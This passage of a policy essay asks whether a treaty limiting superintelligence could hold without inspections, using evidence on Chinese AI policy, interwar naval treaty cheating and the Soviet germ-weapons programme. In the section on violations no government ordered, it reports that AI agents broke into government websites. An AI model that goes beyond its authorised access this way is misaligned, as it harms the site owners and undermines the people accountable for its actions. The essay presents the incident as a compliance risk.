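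Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that competition in AI was an endurance race with a blurred finish line. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, reported his view that wide adoption would decide the race, not a breakthrough by one country. A government that believed this would see little to gain from secretly rushing to build superintelligence.

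But the same plans include automated research and development, which is how AI might start to improve itself. Beijing has also pushed its companies hard to catch up at the frontier. In the spring of 2024, one leading Chinese AI company got calls from ten government agencies in one month, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times as *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. And whatever the planners want, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence.

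The Journal attributes the government's push largely to fear. Beijing was convinced that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. That sounds more like a state seeking security than conquest, though a government with larger ambitions would have made the same decisions.

Hawks point to China's wider aims. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls American and Chinese goals for the world order "fundamentally at odds". Chhabra cites "dual circulation", a Chinese strategy that he says would make China independent of foreign suppliers and leave foreigners dependent on China. Both are evidence of ambition, and a wish to dominate supply chains does make a frontier lead more attractive. But states with conflicting goals have kept agreements that served them. To conclude that China would cheat, hawks must also show that Beijing expects a secret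 programme to advance its goals at an acceptable risk.

If Beijing is mostly interested in applications, it has less reason to cheat on a limit that applies only to frontier training. It also has less reason to sign one, because it may not share the fear that motivates the agreement. A cap on computing capacity would be harder for it to accept, since running AI throughout an economy takes a lot of chips. Its priorities could also change if Washington spent years insisting that superintelligence was dangerous enough to require a treaty, because that might persuade Beijing that superintelligence was worth having.

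This evidence makes it hard to defend putting the chance that China would comply honestly close to zero or close to one. The official texts show rivalry, resentment and some concern about control. They do not show a plan to cheat, but a government would not publish such a plan. A critic could reasonably put the chance of honest compliance below a third, especially for an agreement that nobody could check. But that estimate would rest mostly on the argument from position, which would also lower the chance that the United States would comply honestly.

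### How restraint looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators have their own version of premise 3, in which the United States uses talk of safety to hold China back. They could point to Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that slowing down worldwide "will require cooperation with China" but also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported.

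A Chinese-language commentary in Global Times argued that Amodei wanted to choke off China's supplies first, widen the American lead, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown, according to a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Someone in Washington might see this as sensible bargaining, but in Beijing it looks like an offer to freeze the race just after the United States has pulled further ahead.

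American policy makes that reading plausible. Scholars at Fudan University say American restrictions grew from measures against particular firms under the first Trump administration into a broader system under Biden. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that tighter controls could help the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Tang and Hu dismissed this as commercial self-interest in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (2026). In August, People's Daily attacked reported American plans to exclude countries from a US-led AI alliance if they joined China's, in *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026). According to Common Dreams, China's Commerce Ministry said in September that American accusations were "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

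A Chinese official could also find evidence about the American character to match Chhabra's testimony about the Chinese character. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, as saying of AI that "we have to dominate". Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" and has called warnings of catastrophe a hoax. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The next day he spoke of joint guardrails. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* had already argued in 2025 that American fears about Chinese AI revealed America's "own aggressive intentions".

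Chinese officials' complaints about US chip controls are partly propaganda. They want the controls removed and would call them hostile whatever Washington's motives were. But they could be exaggerating a suspicion they really hold. Most of the published complaints are also about unfair terms, not the risk that Washington would sign an agreement and then cheat.

Beijing also has grounds to predict that the United States would not keep an agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Trump's promises may not bind his own officials either. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that Beijing sees divisions within the administration behind the latest chip curbs, and that the departments run by Bessent and Marco Rubio helped draft them. If Xi is relying on his relationship with Trump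 to restrain American agencies, he must wonder what they will do after Trump leaves office.

The United States is ahead of China in AI and has large military and intelligence agencies that work in secret. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for access to some of those agencies' computing sites. An American negotiator who refused would be asking China to accept the kind of unverified promise that American critics call worthless when China makes it.

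### Violations that the government did not order

A government can intend to keep an agreement and still fail, because compliance also depends on companies and local officials. Under an AI agreement, a company might rent unregistered chips or split a forbidden training run into parts that each fall below the limit. Local officials might help the company because it brings jobs and tax revenue. Some Chinese provinces treat AI companies and data centres as regional champions, so officials there would have reason to ignore violations.

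China's campaign against air pollution shows how a government can fail to comply with its own policy. After the central government set targets in 2013, local officials in some heavily industrial areas under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. Beijing eventually sent its own inspection teams. It was able to impose the rule once it was determined to, but for some years it did not have enough control over its officials.

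American agencies have failed in the same way. Nixon ordered the country's toxin weapons destroyed in 1970. Five years later a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and the agency's director testified that its leadership had not approved this. The quantity was small and the president's policy was sincere, but a foreign government that had discovered the toxin would have had trouble believing that the United States had kept it by mistake.

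AI may add another kind of accident. Veja notes that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that reports of similar incidents at other laboratories followed. If companies cannot always keep their systems within authorised limits, a system might do research that an agreement forbids, even though no one had decided to break it.

A company acting alone is less dangerous than a state programme, because it has to hide from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. The greater danger may be that the other side mistakes the company's violation for state cheating. Suppose Washington is 60 per cent confident that Beijing is honest. It puts the chance of discovering a violation in a given year at 10 per cent if Beijing is honest but has unruly companies, and at 40 per cent if Beijing is cheating. Finding one should reduce its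 confidence to 27 per cent. That is below the one-third threshold, so Washington would withdraw, even though Beijing might have meant to comply.

An accused government's response can help show whether it was cheating. An honest government can close the site, prosecute those responsible and let inspectors see the records. A cheating government would find it much harder to open its records, unless it had prepared a company to take the blame. The SALT agreements of 1972 led to a standing commission where American and Soviet officials could raise doubtful cases privately before either government made a public accusation. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could develop into something similar if they decide that a suspected violation counts as an incident.

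## How Japan and Germany evaded the interwar naval treaties

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty and mostly took each other's word that they were complying. Japan and Germany secretly broke some of the limits and later attacked countries that had largely kept to theirs. If an unverified agreement lets cheaters overtake those who comply, that should have happened under these treaties.

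### What the treaties limited, and who checked

Negotiators measured warships by displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Because that weight changes with the load, the Washington treaty of 1922 defined a "standard" displacement. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, this was the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or spare boiler water. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers.

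| Agreement | Main limits | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | Germany: six armoured ships, with replacements of at most 10,000 tons each; six light cruisers; no submarines | Allied commissions inspected inside Germany for some years |
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, less for France and Italy. No capital ship above 35,000 tons, no cruiser above 10,000 | Governments notified each other |
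| London, 1930 | Japan: about 60 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, equality in submarines | Governments notified each other |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Germany: 35 per cent of British surface tonnage, 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage | Germany notified Britain |

The last three treaties gave nobody the right to board a ship and measure it. Governments reported the size of each new vessel themselves. On 13 November 1935, for instance, the German naval attaché in London gave the British Admiralty the length and width of the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and said they would displace 26,000 tons each, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025).

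Another Anglo-German agreement, in 1937, required each side to report its building programme every year and to send details of large ships four months before starting work on them. Either side could exceed the limits if its security required it, as long as it told the other.

### Germany's submarines and battleships

In July 1922, a group of German shipbuilders set up a design company in The Hague, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, to get round the Versailles ban on submarines. Its chief engineer had led the Krupp company's submarine designers since 1907, according to Weapons and Warfare. According to *The Inter-War Years*, the German navy ministry put money into the firm in 1925, and an order for two Turkish submarines followed. The navy's secret history, *The Fight of the Navy against Versailles, 1919-1935* (1937), catalogued by the Nuremberg Trials Project, covers submarine construction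 in Finland, the Netherlands and Spain between 1927 and 1931.

These foreign boats served as prototypes for the submarines Germany later built for itself, including the Type VII, its main weapon in the Battle of the Atlantic. They also kept a team of designers in practice. Germany put its first new submarine, U-1, into service on 29 June 1935, eleven days after the agreement with Britain made German submarines legal.

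According to *Reichsmarine (Navy) Rearmament*, the German navy bought a Dutch precision-instrument firm so that it could work on aiming equipment for its guns without interference from Allied inspectors, who had no authority in the Netherlands. A naval captain, Walther Lohmann, ran other secret projects until a Berlin newspaper exposed some of them in 1927. The German defence minister lost his job over the scandal, but the Allies did very little about it.

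By September 1933 the German navy had listed 44 measures on arms and organisation and prepared excuses for those that broke the Versailles treaty. An American prosecutor read from the list at Nuremberg, according to the transcript published by PHDN (1945).

Germany's surface ships outgrew their limits more gradually. The three "pocket battleships" of the Deutschland class were supposed to displace 10,000 tons each. *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (Battleship Bismarck Website, 1946) records that Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy, corrected a colleague's total for the three from 30,000 tons to about 34,000. Raeder testified that in 1934 Hitler approved 18,000 to 19,000 tons each for the next two ships, which became Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, although the navy knew that a third gun turret would bring them to about 26,000. Hitler did not want to disturb the coming negotiations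 with Britain by announcing the increase.

The 1935 agreement made ships of 26,000 tons legal, but Germany's declarations were still false. A navy memorandum of 18 February 1938, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), gives Scharnhorst's actual displacement as 31,300 tons. It puts the next class, Bismarck and Tirpitz, at 41,700 tons, though Germany had declared 35,000. For a larger design of 56,200 tons, officials had three false figures to choose from: 43,000, 45,000 and 46,850.

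Raeder admitted the violation but blamed inexperienced designers, who had kept adding bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink. This may explain why the ships grew, but not why Germany failed to report the growth, which the 1937 agreement would have allowed it to do. When the British prosecutor asked him why, Raeder replied that he could not say. The navy lied so that its rivals would not build bigger ships too. According to the memorandum, it did not want to declare more than Britain, Russia or Japan was about to publish, in case others held Germany responsible for an arms race.

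### Japan's cruisers and convertible ships

Japan understated the size of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, according to Hoffman's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991). Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, notes that this gave each ship room for more weapons, armour or fuel, but did not give Japan more ships than the treaties allowed.

Japan evaded the 1930 treaty with the four cruisers of the Mogami class, partly by lying about their weight and partly by using a loophole. The treaty left Japan no room for more heavy cruisers, meaning those with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan therefore built the Mogamis as light cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on mountings designed to take 8-inch guns later. It declared them at 8,500 tons each, but they came out at more than 11,000. The false declaration broke Japan's promise, but the change of guns did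 not, because Japan fitted the bigger guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired.

Japan also avoided the limits on aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty counted only carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, Ryūjō. The London treaty closed this gap by redefining aircraft carriers to include ships of any displacement (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan then built submarine tenders that shipyards could quickly convert into carriers. Three of them became Zuihō, Shōhō and Ryūhō between 1940 and 1942.

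Merchant ships were another reserve of potential warships. Article XIV of the Washington treaty (copy at the National Library of New Zealand) banned any peacetime preparation of merchant ships for use as warships, except strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Japan's best-known conversions, the carriers Hiyō and Junyō, began as liners with naval subsidies, but their builders did not start work until 1939, when Article XIV was no longer in force.

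Hoffman points out that the battleship Yamato, Japan's most famous supposed violation, broke no agreement. The ship displaced about 72,000 tons with fuel aboard, or roughly 63,000 by the treaty measure. Japan began designing it in 1934, the year it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaties, and started construction in 1937, after its withdrawal took effect.

### What the cheating was worth

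The table compares the ships' true size with what their governments had declared or had permission to build. The German figures come from the 1938 memorandum and Raeder's correction, and the others are based on Hoffman. The treaty allowed the two American carriers 33,000 tons each as an exception.

| Ships | Declared or permitted (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland class (three) | 10,000 | About 11,300 | 13% |
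| Scharnhorst and Gneisenau | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck and Tirpitz | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Japanese cruisers | 8,500 to 10,000 | Up to 3,000 more | Up to 30–35% |
| Lexington and Saratoga (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

Other sources give slightly different figures, such as 31,800 tons in MaritimeQuest's *Scharnhorst*. The German heavy cruiser Admiral Hipper may have exceeded its declared displacement by the largest percentage. Germany declared it at 10,000 tons, but it probably displaced around 14,000.

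Cheating on this scale gave Germany better ships but not a larger fleet. Raeder's lawyer told the court that the 1935 agreement allowed Germany 183,750 tons of capital ships. The seven ships in the first three rows actually totaled 180,000 tons, so Germany stayed within its limit even though it lied about nearly every ship. The lies could have helped Germany more later, because the declared figures came to only 152,000 tons and left room on paper for another battleship of almost 32,000 tons. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before that mattered.

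Germany gained much more tonnage by open bargaining than by deception. The false figures hid 28,000 tons, while the 1935 agreement with Britain raised Germany's allowance for capital ships by almost 124,000 tons, from 60,000 (the most that six armoured replacements could weigh under Versailles) to 183,750.

Japan's case is similar. If all 18 of its wartime heavy cruisers had been 3,000 tons over the limit, which is more than Hoffman claims, Japan would have hidden 54,000 tons. Yamato and her sister Musashi, which Japan built after leaving the treaties, added about 126,000 tons between them. Each was about 80 per cent heavier than a treaty battleship.

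Fitting too much into a small ship could also make it dangerous. The torpedo boat Tomozuru belonged to a class that Japan kept under 600 tons because the London treaty did not count vessels that small. Its designers gave it more weapons than the hull could safely carry, and it capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing most of its crew. In September 1935 a typhoon struck the Japanese Fourth Fleet on manoeuvres, tearing the bows off two destroyers and damaging many other ships, including Mogami. The navy then had to strengthen hulls and add ballast across the fleet, which made the ships heavier still. Tomozuru's size was legal, so these failures resulted partly from designing around the limits and not only from breaking them.

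None of this seems to have affected who won the war. Hoffman attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, none of which depended on ship size. The Type 93 torpedo was probably the most important weapon, and more useful to Japan than all its overweight cruisers. It far outranged anything the Americans had. Japan had developed it in secret in the early 1930s, but this broke no treaty because none restricted torpedo research.

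### What London and Washington knew

A government cannot hide a battleship, even if it lies about the ship's specifications. Raeder agreed in court that any foreign naval expert who saw Scharnhorst at sea would know at once that she was far larger than 10,000 tons. The German navy seems to have understood which details it could falsify. The length and width in the attaché's 1935 report match those in the secret 1938 memorandum. Germany instead falsified the weight and the draught, which is the depth of the hull below the waterline. It understated the draught by about a metre for Scharnhorst and 80 centimetres for Bismarck.

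A photograph shows a ship's length and width well, but it cannot settle a dispute about draught, because a ship floats deeper when it carries more fuel. By MaritimeQuest's figures, Scharnhorst weighed 7,100 tons more fully loaded than by the treaty measure. That difference was larger than the 5,300 tons the navy was hiding, so an observer who saw her low in the water would also have needed to know how full her tanks were to detect the excess. Some British planners took the shallow draught Germany had declared as a sign that it intended to use its new battleships against Russia in the Baltic.

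The Admiralty did have doubts. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) studies the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939, and the title suggests that someone put the suspicion in writing. Britain had better evidence about Italy. In 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard could see that she was well above 10,000 tons, but London did not make an issue of it.

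Britain let such evasions pass partly because its main concern was the total size of the German fleet, and an accusation about individual ships might have ended the agreement that limited it. Another reason was that its own side was also open to accusation. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were each 3,000 tons above their limit, though the United States claimed that a clause on protection against air and submarine attack covered the extra weight. Britain also protested at how far the Americans had modernised their old battleships. According to Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of a history of the period by Robert Stern, all the powers bent the rules to some extent.

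The 1935 agreement is more troubling for supporters of unverified deals. Hitler had openly repudiated the Versailles limits on Germany's armed forces that March, and Britain responded by legalising a German fleet several times larger than the treaty had allowed. This would have reassured anyone in Berlin who had worried about the consequences of breaking a treaty.

Early in 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan, which had already left the treaties, declined to answer. The three governments had no proof that it was building larger ships, but they took the refusal as a bad sign and invoked a clause that let them build larger ships themselves. In June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons, and Germany accepted the same figure. The new limit would have made Bismarck's true size legal, little more than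 four months after the German navy wrote its memorandum about hiding it.

The response did not depend on knowing exactly what Japan was building. American intelligence learned the true size of Yamato's guns only around the end of the war.

### Whether the treaties lulled the democracies

Critics of the naval treaties can argue that the treaties harmed the honest parties even if cheating brought no advantage, by persuading voters and legislators that they did not need to spend money on ships. Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is the best-known book-length version of this argument about the United States. If Kaufman is right, a democracy can fall behind an authoritarian rival even when both obey the letter of an agreement.

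Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that Congress was slow to pay for new or modernised ships because it expected the next treaty to limit or scrap them. In Britain, hopes for further disarmament made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask for aircraft carriers it was entitled to build. When Japan turned hostile in the 1930s, both democracies tried to preserve the treaty system instead of treating its collapse as a reason to rearm. Costlow quotes a September 1941 paper in which the Japanese government warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked while it still had a chance.

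The American navy was below its limits. By 1936 Japan had built almost all the carrier tonnage it was allowed, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons short of its larger allowance. Between 1923 and 1932, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. President Hoover requested no new ships. The Washington treaty allowed the United States to fortify Hawaii, but Congress provided almost no money to do so.

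Hoffman uses these facts to draw the opposite conclusion from Costlow's. A limit that the navy never reached cannot have kept it small. Congress had started cutting before there was a treaty. In 1919 it rejected Woodrow Wilson's plan to double its 1916 building programme, and it cut the naval budget again the next year. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930 and was Secretary of War during the Second World War, also blamed the politicians. In his memoirs, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), Stimson wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public" had stopped the building.

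Cruisers and destroyers offer a partial test of whether the treaties were holding the United States back, because until 1930 no treaty limited how many a country could have. If the treaties were the obstacle, the United States should have kept up with Japan in these classes, but it fell behind. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, and 72 postwar destroyers against 12. The 1930 treaty stopped the gap from widening.

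The test is imperfect, since Congress may have neglected cruisers because it expected a treaty on them. The historian Roger Dingman, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks this may have happened in the mid-1920s, when Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two. Costlow could cite that as an example of lulling. However, his first lesson from the same history is that arms treaties mostly ratify decisions politicians have already made. If so, the 1922 treaty resulted from American reluctance to spend, and it is hard to argue that the treaty was also the main cause of that reluctance.

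Politicians also changed course while the treaties were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt began building warships soon after taking office in 1933, and a year later Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. Roosevelt treated the treaty limits as a target to build up to, but the programme was slow. Krepon notes that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942.

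The evidence supports a weaker version of the lulling argument. The hope of new treaties probably gave politicians in the democracies an excuse to delay rearming for a few years after the danger had become visible, but the democracies had mostly disarmed on their own. It is also unclear whether the United States would have been better off without the treaties. Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength without the Washington treaty, compared with 60 per cent under it. Lexington and Saratoga, which became two of the navy's most useful ships, were completed as carriers only because the treaty had stopped work on them as battlecruisers. John Jordan's history of the fleets of the 1920s, reviewed in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, does not find the treaty disastrous for any country that signed it.

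Japanese politics did more damage to the treaty system than secret shipbuilding. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō accepted the lower ratio in 1922 because he knew Japan could not win a building race with the United States and wanted a treaty to limit American shipbuilding. Another admiral, Katō Kanji, reportedly wept and swore revenge. Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed the 1930 treaty through despite naval opposition. Within weeks a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's faction then forced the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts. The people who took Japan out of the treaties in the 1930s were not those who had signed them, so even a perfectly accurate judgement of Japan's intentions in 1922 would have been out of date by then.

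### How far ships resemble data centres

The naval record is encouraging for limits on large, countable things. Without any inspectors, Japan and Germany kept roughly to their permitted totals for capital ships but exceeded the size limits on individual vessels, by perhaps 40 per cent in the worst case. A cap on the number of large AI data centres might work similarly. Satellites would count the buildings, so a cheater would be tempted to declare them accurately and understate the number of chips inside. The honest party could probably tolerate a cheater gaining 20 per cent more computing capacity this way.

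The honest parties also had years to respond while warships were being built, and they may not have that long with AI. Germany first laid down Scharnhorst in February 1934 and put her into service in January 1939. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the treaties and took another four to complete Yamato. A developer can train a model in months and would not have to announce its plans. Its owner can then copy the finished model at almost no cost, whereas Germany had to build each battleship separately and lost Bismarck on her first operation.

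Small advantages may also matter more in AI. A battleship that is 20 per cent heavier is somewhat harder to sink, but nobody expected one to win a war by itself. If an AI system could help design its successor, a modest hidden lead might grow until rivals were unable to catch up, and a margin that the Admiralty could overlook in 1936 might be decisive. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) criticises arms control theorists for drawing their assumptions almost entirely from the superpowers and nuclear weapons. Reasoning about AI only from battleships would risk a similar mistake.

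The work at IvS resembles secret AI research more closely than any of the battleships do. A small group of specialists, working in another country under a commercial name, kept up a forbidden skill for more than a decade and delivered finished designs as soon as Germany could use them. Counting ships in German harbours would not have revealed any of this. But IvS gave Germany only a quick start, since it still had to build each submarine, and it had only 57 when the war began.

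## Soviet germ weapons under a treaty without inspections

The best historical evidence that an agreement is worthless if cheating cannot be caught is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies. It also secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

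### Why Washington gave up its own germ weapons

The United States decided to give up germ weapons before there was a treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969. According to the National Security Archive, the White House ordered studies on 28 May and received the results on 10 November. On 25 November President Nixon announced the decision and said the country would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

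The review had found no compelling military advantage in these weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests two further motives for Nixon's decision to renounce them. The first was to give other countries the misleading impression that the weapons were not worth having. Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and American planners feared that poor countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The second was the heavy criticism he faced over the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

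These two accounts disagree about how well germ weapons worked, but in both, the United States expected to be better off without such weapons, whatever Moscow did. Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, officials at an autumn meeting discussed how large a chemical arsenal the United States needed for retaliation, and the country kept one.

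The White House did not assume that other countries would follow its example. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put Nixon's decision into effect, Kissinger told the director of the CIA to keep watching other countries' germ-weapons capabilities.

### What the convention left out

Britain proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The text banned members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. But the two powers deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

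Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members could keep dangerous germs for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory was legal depended largely on what its owners intended. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

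At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973–74. It appeared to be a civilian network that made vaccines and other medical products, and parts of it did make them. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities altogether, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea.

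Estimates of the workforce vary, partly because they cover different things. Most estimates for Biopreparat alone are between 30,000 and 40,000. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, put the whole programme at about 60,000. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Presumably far fewer knew they were working on weapons.

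By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them. It also had at least seven or eight plants that together could begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if the government expected a major war.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. At least 66 people died. The military did not tell even the local health authorities about the leak, although doctors might have saved more patients if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

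American agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory but could not prove it. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to present the official account, in which 79 of 96 patients had caught anthrax from food. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, and three of his later co-authors heard the presentation and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence.

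Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could investigate the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but the researchers obtained a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also read gravestones and asked relatives where the victims had spent their days (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

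Of the 66 patients Meselson and colleagues could place, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, but rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve classes that began that day at a neighbouring army base. The team concluded that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

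Some careful scientists therefore found the false story plausible for about a decade. Although a violation had killed dozens of people in a large city, American intelligence had no evidence that could settle the matter in public.

### A defector and an admission

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme to British and American officials. The convention had by then been in force for 14 years and seven months. If the risk of such a disclosure was the same every month, a programme would have an even chance of going that long without one at a monthly risk of about 0.4 per cent. One case cannot establish the real risk, but that figure is far below the 5 per cent in the earlier example of a hidden AI programme.

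The Soviet work continued after it was exposed. Washington and London protested in March 1990 and raised the subject up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg reports that Politburo papers show Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he denied its existence to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. Kydd treats Gorbachev's troop cuts as a convincing sign of good faith. Those cuts were real, so a government can make a sacrifice on one kind of weapon while lying about another.

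The two Western governments were also dealing with Gorbachev on other issues, including German reunification and nuclear arms cuts, and they did not publicly make their relations with him depend on resolving the violation. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes something similar in disputes over American-Soviet nuclear treaties, which often depended more on politics than on technical evidence. The main factor was how committed the parties were to arms control as a way of protecting themselves.

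Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He promised to abolish the programme, but more defectors reported that it was continuing. In September Russia agreed to let outsiders into its military laboratories, then drew out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. In its compliance report for 2019, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what remained of the programme.

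### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ research. After Nixon's announcement, they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. The Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme a few months later.

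Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their standard history of the programme that this deception may have led to the massive growth of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But in 2014 Leitenberg, citing interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, although they date from long after that decision. Both judgements could be right if false reports led officials to order more anthrax within a programme they would have expanded anyway.

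Some participants in the Soviet programme believed that the United States had one too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American germ-weapons sites as a Soviet inspector and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. Soviet intelligence had never found the supposed American programme, but that did not prove there was none. Without inspections, the United States could not convince the Soviets that it was complying with the treaty.

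The United States has since made its own compliance harder to judge. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defence secrets. That September The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The agency regarded this as defensive research, but lawyers disagreed about whether the convention allowed it.

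Soviet institutions also had their own reasons to continue. The programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not start as a response to an American programme. Leitenberg says that a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept it going. Soviet genetics had fallen behind under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics and had Stalin's support, and biologists could use military money to catch up.

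This makes it hard to treat the decision as a calculation about what would benefit the country. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) describes hugely expensive research that "added nothing to the country's security". If this is right, Moscow cheated for two decades without making the country safer. A government deciding whether to trust a rival should therefore ask which of the rival's ministries and scientists would gain from a secret programme, as well as whether the state would.

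### What the United States lost by complying

Premise 5 depends on whether the United States would have been better off without the convention, and the outcome looks almost the same either way. Nixon had renounced germ weapons more than two years before the United States signed, so the country would probably have had none even without the convention. The Soviet Union had decided to expand its program before signing, and without the convention it could have done so openly.

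The convention made it harder for a later president to rebuild an American arsenal. This may not have weakened American security much, since the United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet weapons also had limited reach. Leitenberg describes spray tanks for medium bombers and bomblets dropped from aircraft, neither of which could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were in Europe and China, so America's allies were in more danger than America was.

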